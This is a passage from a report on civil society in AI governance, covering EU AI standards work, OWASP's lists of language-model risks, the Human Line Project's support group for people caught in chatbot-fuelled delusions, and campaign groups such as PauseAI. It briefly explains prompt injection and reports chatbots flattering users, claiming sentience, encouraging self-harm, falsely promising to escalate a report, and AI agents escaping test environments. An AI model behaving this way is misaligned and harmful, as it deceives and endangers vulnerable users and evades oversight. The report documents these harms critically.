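Their influence is greater while a draft is still being debated, because consensus gives weight to anyone who keeps objecting. SBS has probably gained the most, because it leads the working group that produced EN 18286. A working group's leader decides what it discusses and when a dispute is over, which could easily give SBS more influence than one vote among dozens.

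Other organisations take part without this special status. The Commission names 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a small Dutch non-profit. The Commission also says that many more experts in law and fundamental rights have joined than for any earlier product-safety standards. That is plausible, but the earlier numbers would be easy to exceed, because experts on machinery seldom had to consider whether a product discriminated against anyone.

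In *Inclusive AI Governance* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined the obstacles civil society organisations face in standards work. It found that the work takes a lot of time, the procedures are obscure and industry dominates the meetings. Few civil society organisations could get EU funding for it. The institute recommended funding a wider range of groups, as well as individuals, and creating a central hub to help them.

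The Commission's June 2025 evaluation of the system reached similar conclusions about the recognised organisations. It found that EU funding covers most of their costs, but they still struggle with the length of the process, the way the standards bodies are run and a shortage of people with the right skills. Weak participation at national level also reduces their influence in Europe, because the national bodies cast the votes.

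An unpaid individual faces all these problems without a grant. Some national standards bodies charge for a seat. The work on EN 18286 took more than three years, much of it on weekdays, and newcomers first have to learn terms such as "prEN" (a draft European standard) and work out which of several committees to join. Few people have both AI expertise and enough free time for this, and many of those who do would rather spend that time testing chatbots.

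Confidentiality makes recruiting them even harder. Under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents should stay among the bodies involved. JTC 21's inclusiveness group, which SBS and ETUC proposed and which began work in January 2023, publishes a newsletter to keep the public informed. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers, and CEN and CENELEC cite it as evidence that they have done more than usual to explain the AI standards. But ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) had to tell readers in its November 2025 issue that all projects under way were confidential and that they should ask their national body for details.

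Confidentiality also makes it very hard to show that civil society has changed a standard. The clearest public dispute over content was about what "risk" means. JTC 21 could have saved a lot of work by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, but the Commission rejected it as a basis for the Act's quality management duty. ISO's standard covers risks to the organisation that uses it, such as a fine or a damaged reputation, which a company could manage well by preventing lawsuits. The Act, however, covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

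JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, as a consumer group or union would have wanted. But the Commission made that decision, and it could refuse to cite anything else. ANEC and ETUC may have pushed for the same thing in meetings, or the experts may have needed no persuading. Without the minutes, an outsider can't tell whether civil society influenced the outcome.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

After its report, CEO asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that drafted EN 18286. The Commission replied in late August that it didn't receive agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

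Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they attended meetings and advised on the law. Five members of the unit responsible had logins for the platform where CEN and CENELEC posted the minutes after each meeting. The Commission could apparently read the minutes whenever it liked, but did not consider that it held them. CEO could have asked the Commission to reconsider but didn't. CEO had already taken its wider concerns to the Ombudsman in a complaint filed in July 2025.

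Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) wanted rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission. Under these rules, the Commission would publish the affiliations of people who draft standards, along with minutes and working documents, and would do more to balance the interests represented. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September and sent the Commission a long list of questions (Anjinho, 2025).

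CEO's legal argument rested on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about a building standard, the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies produce them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that the public interest required disclosing harmonised standards, which people previously had to buy. CEO argued that if a standard is law, the public should also be able to see who wrote it and how.

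The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it appears in the Official Journal. Until then, it said, the 2024 judgment doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also objected to applying the expert-group rules, because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every AI company from JTC 21.

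That objection is strong against a ban on conflicts of interest but weak against publishing affiliations, because an engineer can disclose that they work for Microsoft and still take part. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business. The two organisations' members make money by selling standards, so early drafts may well have commercial value, but a list of participants' employers seems less likely to.

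The code of conduct for JTC 21 meetings forbids participants from revealing who said what, or which organisation that person came from, without consent. This secrecy is easier to defend because it can help people compromise. An engineer might admit in private that a competitor's stricter test is better, but not if the remark could appear in a newspaper. That is a reason to keep individual remarks private, but it doesn't require keeping the membership secret too.

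By April 2026 the Commission had persuaded Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, on several points, including how it monitored the committee, but not on transparency. She wrote to the Commission's president that the court had never decided whether the public's right to see a finished standard extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

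The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, the term for an EU institution's failure to act properly. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that its reviews of finished standards were meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more open, and sent it a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office made this call for openness the headline of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

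The Ombudsman's finding went against CEO, but she supported its main concern. CEO may not get much more than that, because the Ombudsman can't give the Commission orders and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. In the 16 months between the complaint and the end of the inquiry, EN 18286, the first AI standard, went through its enquiry, vote, publication and citation, so any new openness will come too late for it.

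One immediate benefit of the complaint was the Commission's 17-page reply, which gives a detailed public account of who follows JTC 21, what they can see and how much the recognised organisations receive. CEO had asked some of the same questions itself and received much shorter answers.

### The October 2026 reform

In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation. The new regulation would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and clarify when it may use common specifications instead. Companies could also use interim documents to help show compliance before the full standard is ready. The Commission expects that these measures and greater use of outside organisations' work will cut the average time for a standard from six years to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). EN 18286 took less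 than four years under the existing rules, so the new target would not have made it quicker.

The proposal would also strengthen the duty of European and national bodies to involve small firms, civil society, universities and public authorities effectively in the work. It would add transparency and accountability requirements and make standards developed under EU law available in free online repositories. The free access provision would mostly put the 2024 judgment into legislation. The new transparency requirements could matter more to CEO, but only if they cover minutes and the employers of experts.

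The European Parliament and the member states still have to examine the proposal, and lobbying has begun. OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open-source software, welcomed the proposal. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, SBS and two other business groups support its aims but call for stronger representation of small firms. SBS already leads the working group behind the first AI standard, so its call suggests that even recognised organisations feel they have little security.

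ANEC worries that faster procedures will exclude groups like itself. In *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation*, it supports timely standards but warns that fast-tracking could weaken participation and consensus. It wants alternatives to full standards to be a last resort and everyone to take part in writing them. It also asks for stable public funding and a permanent team of lawyers, engineers and consumer specialists inside the Commission to check standards against the law.

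ANEC's concern is well founded. When a deadline is brought forward, a large company can put more people on the project, but a consumer body with one AI specialist has to choose which drafts to leave unread, and a volunteer may have to give up. If the new law shortens the timetable without paying for more participants, it will increase industry's share of the work even if the number of seats stays the same. A duty to ensure "effective" participation might prevent this, provided someone measures it. Publishing a yearly count of experts by employer would be an easy way to start, and would settle the argument between CEO and the Commission.

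### OWASP's faster lists

In May 2023, the month of the Commission's first request, a group of security specialists began writing a much simpler document, a list of the worst security risks in applications built on language models. Steve Wilson, a software executive, led the work under the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its similar list of the ten worst risks in web applications.

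The group published its first version on 1 August 2023, after about two months. Nearly 500 people had joined, and more than 125 contributed actively. They wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. They ranked prompt injection first. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. OWASP issued a substantially revised list in November 2024 and a separate one for AI agents in December 2025, when JTC 21 had yet to publish its first standard for the Act.

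OWASP had a far easier job than Europe's standards bodies. In its list of ten risks, it could warn that prompt injection is dangerous and suggest defences. For a harmonised standard, the standards bodies have to set requirements that are precise enough for an auditor to check and that match the wording of a law, and national bodies across Europe have to agree to them. OWASP can also correct a mistake in its list a few months later, whereas a mistake in a cited standard could give a company legal protection for an unsafe product.

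OWASP's lists have no legal force, and companies use them by choice. The lists are free and short, and a security team can apply one without asking a lawyer. This gives them real authority, but it is fragile because a company can ignore any item that is too expensive to fix.

OWASP did not avoid industry influence either. Its contributors came from AI companies, cloud providers and security firms as well as universities. OWASP calls them volunteers, but anyone who contributed during paid working hours was an employer-paid expert, like many members of JTC 21. Some of their employers sell protection against the risks on the list, and security companies sponsor the wider project. A firm that sells a product to block prompt injection has a commercial interest in seeing that risk ranked first. Prompt injection is still a serious problem, and OWASP makes such interests easier to spot by crediting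 contributors publicly, often with their employers.

OWASP's approach is also easier because its subject is security. Attackers can demonstrate a security flaw, and specialists from competing companies will usually agree that it exists. They have less reason to agree on how much error is acceptable when software sorts job applications, or who should bear the consequences of mistakes. Applicants and unions have a stake in those questions, but an online group of security engineers would probably include few of either. JTC 21 has its faults, but it does include people whose job is to represent these groups.

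The two systems already overlap. Another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, publishes a free guide to AI security that anyone can contribute to. It has a formal liaison with CEN and CENELEC and, by its own account, has contributed dozens of pages to JTC 21's work on the Act's cybersecurity standard. Rob van der Veer of the Dutch firm Software Improvement Group founded it, so employer-paid work matters here too. But the Exchange wrote its material in public, so when the standard comes out, anyone will be able to compare the two texts and see what the committee kept. Experts on JTC 21 can generally reuse their own contributions, so ANEC and ETUC could probably allow the same comparison by publishing the wording they proposed.

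## The Human Line Project and the evidence of people harmed by chatbots

Experts on standards committees and testers at organised events seldom meet anyone a chatbot has harmed. The Human Line Project, a small Canadian non-profit, works mainly with such people. It runs an online support group for people who developed delusions or had other crises during long conversations with chatbots, and for their families. It also collects accounts of these crises, many of which would never reach the AI Incident Database because its editors depend on press reports. OpenAI and government agencies also have evidence about these crises, including some that the group can't see.

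### From Reddit to a support group

In March 2025 a relative of Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach in Trois-Rivières, Quebec, emailed the family saying he had used ChatGPT to develop an AI that was sentient and capable of love. Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (2025) reports that the man had no history of mental illness, but soon cut off everyone in the family except Brisson. Police found that he had apparently not eaten or slept for days and took him to a psychiatric hospital, where he spent three weeks. He kept messaging the chatbot from the ward, and it replied that it would never leave him.

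Brisson found little help for families like his. He wrote two questionnaires and sent them to over 100 people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six described a death or a stay in hospital. He launched the Human Line Project at the end of March, before his relative came home.

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, was one of the Reddit users Brisson contacted. In NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brooks describes asking ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025. As the conversation continued, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a kind of mathematics that could break encryption, and he warned the authorities in Canada and the United States. He stopped believing this after he put the claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually replied that they were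 impossible.

Brisson, Brooks and a man who goes by Dex were among the first members of a group chat on Reddit, which later moved to Discord. Futurism counted over two dozen active members in July 2025. There were nearly 200 that November, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, and about 400 by mid-2026, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*.

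### Who does the work

Brooks became the group's first employee in autumn 2025 and now oversees its moderators. Patriquin counted about 15 employees and volunteers that November, so most of them were probably unpaid. One moderator, James, withholds his surname to protect his job elsewhere. He once spent $900 on computer equipment to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI, and realised what had happened to him when he read about Brooks in the New York Times. Brisson and the group's vice-president, Benjamin Dorey, funded the project with $65,000 of their savings.

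New members first meet a moderator on a video call. They then write an introduction explaining why they joined and read other members' introductions. The Discord server is open day and night, and about 20 people attend the group's four weekly video meetings. Moderators tell members that the group is not a replacement for therapy. They use the LEAP method, an approach to people with psychosis that relies on empathy and finding common ground instead of arguing them out of a belief.

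Former users say it helps to see how similar their stories are. Someone who thinks a chatbot has chosen him alone for a great discovery may start to doubt it after reading several other people's accounts of being chosen. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, had spent six months believing that he and ChatGPT were teaching other AI models to feel empathy. He saw Brooks on CNN, noticed that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both of them, and got in touch. James values the disagreement he gets from other members, because ChatGPT almost never disagreed with him.

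Moderators say the group has pulled several people back from a breakdown. That is plausible, but Brisson and Brooks say they have the most success with people who have already begun to doubt their delusions, and some of those people might have recovered anyway. Delusions about mathematics or science are easier to challenge than spiritual ones because someone can check the claims. Brooks asks how anyone can tell a spiritual believer that they are wrong.

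### What the case count contains

The Human Line Project's staff and volunteers look through Reddit and other forums for reports of harm and send questionnaires to the people involved, or to worried friends and relatives. They ask whether the person lost a job or went into hospital, whether they believe the AI is conscious, and how their behaviour has changed. By July 2025 the group had received just over 50 completed questionnaires, and by late November it had over 240 cases. Stephen (2026) quotes a March 2026 Guardian article reporting that the group had collected stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations.

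None of these profiles describes how the group checks a case. Patriquin writes that the group has "documented" its cases, while Harrison Dupré calls them claims, which is the safer word. Some cases have good support. Patriquin saw screenshots of the relative's messages, and Brooks has shared his whole transcript. But a questionnaire can't establish that a chatbot caused a death, and relatives may know little about what else was going on in the person's life. The group could make its total much more convincing by having an outside clinician check a sample of cases against chat logs and medical records, with the consent of the people concerned.

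### Where the evidence went

The best-documented use of the group's material is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some had answered the researchers' own survey. Others sent their logs through the Human Line Project. With their consent, the project had identifying details removed before the researchers saw the logs.

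The logs held 391,562 messages, too many to read closely. The team defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and had a Gemini model label every message. On a sample of 560, the model's labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long on average. The people most absorbed in the conversation may also have been the most likely to fall in love, so this doesn't show that romance kept people talking.

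Moore and colleagues checked every message labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69. In the exchanges that followed, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. In most places, they report that chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but in one passage they give 17%. This is probably a slip, since it is also roughly their figure for how often chatbots discouraged violence. They also report in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest and in another that 15 did.

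These findings would have been hard to get without the group, because companies hold the chat logs and seldom share them. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so they can describe how such conversations go but not how often they happen. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, now an old model. The study also relied partly on help from AI companies. OpenAI and Google provided free use of their models, and OpenAI made a gift. The results are unfavorable to OpenAI, so there's no obvious sign that this support influenced them.

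The Human Line Project referred Brooks to Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit in Washington. In November 2025 Jain's organisation and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, including one for Brooks. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT caused delusions, mental health crises and suicides. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

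Journalists used the group's contacts and sent it new members, so the same few people appear again and again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed Brooks's transcript of over a million words after a New York Times reporter introduced them. Toronto Life also told Brooks's story, and Florida's attorney general then used the magazine's article in a lawsuit. These all concern one man's conversations, though a reader who came across all of them might take them for independent evidence of a widespread problem.

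The group's contact with legislators has had fewer visible results. Harrison Dupré reports that it has talked with lawmakers in the United States and Canada, but doesn't connect these talks to any bill. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or feed false beliefs. The letter addressed the same harm the group describes, but press coverage and the lawsuits could just as easily have prompted it.

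The support group's influence on the companies is even harder to trace. When Brooks realised that his discovery was false, he tried to report the problem through ChatGPT. As Adler (2025) describes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, ChatGPT falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. OpenAI has since changed how its models respond to signs of delusion, but it credits its own data and the clinicians it consulted and doesn't mention the support group.

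### OpenAI's percentages

OpenAI can search for signs of crisis across all of its users, and it published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These categories overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

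OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users at the time, so its 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania comes to about 560,000 people a week, and its estimate for suicidal planning to about 1.2 million. The Hustle later applied the 0.07% to a billion people who had used ChatGPT in a month and got nearly 700,000. That calculation is unreliable because it combines a weekly rate with a monthly total and assumes the rate hadn't changed. Multiplying the weekly number by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, since the same person may show signs for many weeks.

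Small errors matter a great deal when counting something this rare. Suppose that 240,000 of the 800 million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's software found all of them but also wrongly flagged four in every 10,000 of the rest. It would flag about 320,000 people by mistake and report the same total of 560,000, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. The software could also miss people who hide their symptoms, which would make the estimate too low. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

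The Human Line Project's count can't show whether OpenAI's estimate is accurate. The group had collected nearly 250 cases by November 2025, while OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 ChatGPT users had possible symptoms in a given week. Even if the true weekly number were as low as 56,000 or as high as 5.6 million, a few volunteers searching Reddit could still have found about 250 cases in eight months. The group's count is also hard to compare with OpenAI's because it adds up reports of harm from several companies' chatbots over many months.

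Neither count shows how many people became ill because of a chatbot. Some of the 560,000 would have had psychosis or mania anyway. Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* quotes clinical psychologist Mallory Klaunig, who notes that psychosis most often begins between the late teens and early twenties, an age at which many people also use chatbots. Many first episodes will therefore happen to heavy users by coincidence. Brooks was in his late forties with no psychiatric history, so his case is harder to explain that way, but one case can't show how common such harm is. To find out, researchers would need to compare heavy chatbot users with otherwise similar people over time.

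Hospital records could help, because clinicians diagnose their patients and know how many they see. Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large sample of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. In November 2025, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco released what appeared to be the first medical case study of a new psychosis associated with AI. They could examine their patient, but the Human Line Project had worked much faster and already had nearly 250 reports.

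OpenAI also decides what to count as an improvement. It estimated that in difficult mental health conversations, an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on such conversations found 39% fewer undesirable answers. Their involvement makes the claim more credible, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But OpenAI wrote the standards and chose which results to publish, and it warns that later measurements may not be comparable. Outsiders therefore can't use these figures to tell whether the number of crises is rising or falling.

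OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only gradually, over one or more conversations, which is how Brooks's delusion developed. This work so far covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it might miss a user who is losing his job and family over an imaginary discovery but never mentions harming himself or anyone else.

### What the FTC and Florida can find out

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand figures that companies choose not to publish. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions (FTC, 2025). The companies must also explain how they make money from users' attention, how they measure harm before and after release, and what they tell users and parents about the risks.

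The FTC could use this information to compare companies, which neither OpenAI nor a support group can do. It could learn, for example, whether one company counts only explicit threats of suicide while another counts vaguer signs. But the study concentrates on children and teenagers. Holyoak, the commissioner who had encouraged it, wanted to know how companion chatbots affect young people's relationships and mental health. That focus leaves out adults like Brooks, or Brisson's relative, who was in his fifties. The orders also don't accuse anyone of breaking the law, because the FTC issued them under a power meant for studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

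The FTC opened a wider investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The investigation concerns risks to consumers, but it followed growing alarm about AI agents that had escaped their test environments, so the FTC may give delusions little attention.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, accusing them of deceptive and unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). California used a similar combination of laws against OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. Florida's case is much broader, covering suicides, shootings, children's use of ChatGPT and invented legal citations.

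Florida devotes five paragraphs to Brooks. It argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking because long conversations yield training data and sell subscriptions. ChatGPT told Brooks that he needed the paid version to develop his theory, and he bought it immediately. The state also cites Adler's finding that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Florida cites the Toronto Life article for all of this and doesn't cite the Human Line Project. The group helped make Brooks's story widely known, but there's no evidence that Florida used the group's case collection.

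A lawsuit can examine one person's case more thoroughly than a questionnaire or an automated search can. Lawyers can demand internal documents and chat logs, question witnesses under oath and ask psychiatrists whether the chatbot probably caused the harm. That takes years, and even a successful lawsuit wouldn't show how many other users had the same experience. Much of Florida's complaint comes from news reports, published studies and other people's lawsuits, so it adds little new evidence until OpenAI has to produce its own records.

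### Risks to members and volunteers

Some people come to the group in the middle of an emergency. Harrison Dupré describes a mother who flew to her adult son after ChatGPT and methamphetamine had worsened his paranoia. At night she sat at the top of the stairs, texting suicide hotlines and Dex, while her son screamed and threw things in the basement. Dex was probably a great comfort to her, but he isn't a clinician, and if he had misjudged the danger, he might have had no professional supervisor to correct him.

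The group was easier to join at first, and several people still in crisis got in, posted long AI-generated messages about their delusions and argued that the delusions were true. AI enthusiasts also joined to harass members. In response, moderators introduced the video calls to screen people. They also follow up with members who relapse, some of whom return within days. The group refers people to counselling services, and its members include a few mental health professionals. These precautions are sensible, but a video call is a weak way to assess someone's risk of suicide.

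Families and former users can also upset one another. Someone who has just come out of a delusion may still speak of their chatbot with reverence, which is painful for people like Dex, who says his wife left to talk to spirits through ChatGPT. Families now have their own channels and meetings, although most of the server remains open to everyone. Contact between the two groups can also help. James says that hearing from families showed him where his own delusion might have led.

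Clinicians seem to have publicly criticised the chatbots rather than the group. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) reports that psychologists are pushing for safeguards to protect vulnerable users. AMI-Québec, a mental health organisation, describes the Human Line Project in an article on the problem, but this is not a clinical endorsement of the group's methods. Moore and colleagues, whose team includes a psychiatrist, write that talking about suicidal thoughts can help if it takes account of each patient's circumstances, and doubt that chatbots can do this well. Untrained volunteers may also find it difficult.

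Moderators take on other people's crises while still recovering from their own. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after his delusion ended and is in therapy. He says he receives as many emails from people who insist his discovery was real as from people asking for help. Dex calls his work a kind of "wish fulfillment" because he gives others the help he wanted when his marriage was breaking up. He is still looking for something that might get through to his wife. These experiences make both men good listeners, but could also make it hard for them to stop doing this work.

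Brooks is the group's employee, its best-known case and a plaintiff against OpenAI, roles that would be easier to keep apart in a larger organisation. Brisson told The Hustle that he first reacted to his relative's illness by thinking of "the next mass tort", a lawsuit with many victims. The group then put members in touch with the lawyers who represent Brooks. People with a strong claim deserve a lawyer, and none of the profiles mentions a fee for referrals. Still, someone who has just emerged from a delusion is poorly placed to decide whether to sue, and should be able to get support without discussing a lawsuit.

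The records put people's privacy at risk. A relative can fill in a questionnaire about someone who still trusts the chatbot and has never agreed to share their psychiatric history. Chat logs may contain sexual fantasies, drug use and threats of violence. Moore and colleagues don't plan to release their collection of logs in full, and members often give journalists only a middle name or pseudonym. But OpenAI's lawyers have demanded private communications from the Midas Project, and a group that helps people sue the company could receive a similar demand.

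Self-selection shapes all the group's evidence. People who still believe their chatbot rarely ask to join, and others may be too ashamed or too ill, or may never have heard of the group. Those who do join have usually begun to see the chatbot as the cause of their trouble. They may tell their stories in similar terms, partly because they have read one another's introductions. Accounts written before a person met other members are therefore especially valuable.

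The project also depends heavily on Brisson. In November 2025 he and Dorey expected to spend another $350,000 on expansion over the next year. By mid-2026 Brisson thought the proceeds of his earlier businesses could fund the project for about another year and a half, after which it would need new funding. Exhaustion could end the work sooner, as it often does for unpaid software maintainers. If the group closed, about 400 people would lose a place to seek support at night, and Brisson would have to decide what to do with hundreds of accounts of other people's breakdowns.

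## Protest and campaign groups such as PauseAI and Irreplaceable

PauseAI and Irreplaceable want companies to stop developing more powerful AI, at least for now. They march, recruit supporters and press legislators to make the companies stop. The Human Line Project instead helps people whom chatbots have already harmed.

A campaign group can demand a complete halt to AI development, tell voters who opposes it and repeat the demand every month. Regulators and standards bodies may not do this. Officials at the EU AI Office apply existing law and would overstep their role if they campaigned for a different one. Experts on a standards committee can argue about how to test a hiring program, but not about whether anyone should build it. However, campaign groups can't see what happens inside AI companies, and nobody has to respond to their demands.

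### PauseAI's chapters

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023 as little more than a chat server and a weekly call. The group demands a binding treaty that would halt the training of the most capable AI systems worldwide, as its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and colleagues explain in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026). Joseph Miller, who runs the British chapter, adds in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that an international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems, and that any large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman one. PauseAI mostly leaves the wording of the treaty to policy organisations.

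Fournes and colleagues explain their approach with an imaginary member of the European Parliament. A policy expert convinces her that advanced AI is dangerous, but none of her voters has written to her about it, so she turns back to the subjects they do write about. At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group but asked for more public support, which PauseAI tries to supply.

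When the German chapter starts a local group, a full-time volunteer plans a first event with people in the city, travels there, and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others. The national chapter suggests activities and tries to keep the group going if its leader has to leave, because some groups have ended after one person left.

Each national chapter adopts the same mission, public positions and code of conduct, and otherwise largely runs itself. The central organisation, PauseAI Global, can withdraw a chapter's licence to use the name. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders, although outsiders can easily confuse it with PauseAI Global.

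By mid-2026 PauseAI was present in more than 15 countries and had thousands of supporters and volunteers. Far fewer did regular work. In Britain, Miller estimated that about 20 people gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and that perhaps another 100 would turn up fairly reliably when asked.

Two founders of the Australian chapter described their work in comments beneath Fournes's essay. One, a maths teacher with no political connections, began writing to politicians in early 2025 and found some would meet him. The other spent about six hours on a first email, then met a politician's assistant who said no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. In Tasmania, a single letter was enough to get a meeting. The chapter now shares sample emails and can send an experienced volunteer to a first meeting.

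PauseAI now has a paid core team. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave it money in 2025, and PauseAI advertised four paid jobs. PauseAI also offers grants, typically under €2,000, for one-off projects such as an event or a survey, and separate stipends for long-term volunteers. Someone who receives a stipend is not strictly a volunteer, even if the sum is far below a salary.

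### Irreplaceable's coalition

PauseAI recruits individuals, whereas Irreplaceable, an American non-profit launched in August 2026, began by bringing organisations together. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national labour unions. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), the group aims to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to win federal legislation.

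Irreplaceable called a national walkout for 20 October. Its appeal, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen, Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Such organisations already have mailing lists and people who know how to run a demonstration, so Irreplaceable could hold protests across the country within about two months of its launch, while PauseAI took almost three years to gather 300 people in London.

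A coalition this broad may be hard to hold together. Protesters outside OpenAI's office carried signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Someone who came because of water might be satisfied with a law on data centres, which would not address another protester's fear of human extinction. Most of the partners also lean left, which could make it harder to win Republican votes in Congress.

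*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has supporters from a wider political range. PauseAI endorsed it alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. But an organisation can sign a declaration without its members giving any time.

Humans in Control, one of Irreplaceable's partners, tries to mobilise voters. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow took over as director that August. Its charity recruits and trains volunteers and gives public talks, while a second legal body does the work with election candidates that US law bars the charity from funding. Paid staff recruit the volunteers.

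### Turnout

Irreplaceable's walkout took place at 50 US cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every site had drawn that many, about 1,200 people would have taken part. The number of sites is a poor guide to turnout, though some may have drawn many more people.

PauseAI's British protests have grown since the first one in 2023. Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only he and one other person attended it. In February 2026 PauseAI marched past AI companies' offices in London with Pull the Plug, a group more concerned with AI's present harms. On its *About Us* page, Pull the Plug asks the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions.

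About 1,000 people joined PauseAI's march from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November 2026, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (CiudadCCS, a Caracas newspaper) and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026, on a small AI news site). Both outlets may have relied on the organisers' estimate, so this figure is less certain than KQED's for San Francisco.

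| Date | Protest | Reported turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in London | 2 | Miller, quoted by Foot |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, King's Cross, London | About 300; Pull the Plug estimated 500 | Miller |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's walkout, OpenAI's San Francisco office | About two dozen | KQED |
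| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, central London | About 1,000 | CiudadCCS and Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, central London | Hundreds | Mills |

Miller wrote in early 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests was doubling roughly every seven months, though he later told a commenter not to take the number too seriously. Growth from 300 people in February to 1,000 in November would mean doubling about every five months. But if Pull the Plug's count of 500 for February is right, attendance doubled only once in nine months. Miller says turnout depends heavily on how much organising goes into a protest. One in February 2025 was unusually small because he was busy, so the trend partly reflects how much time he had to organise.

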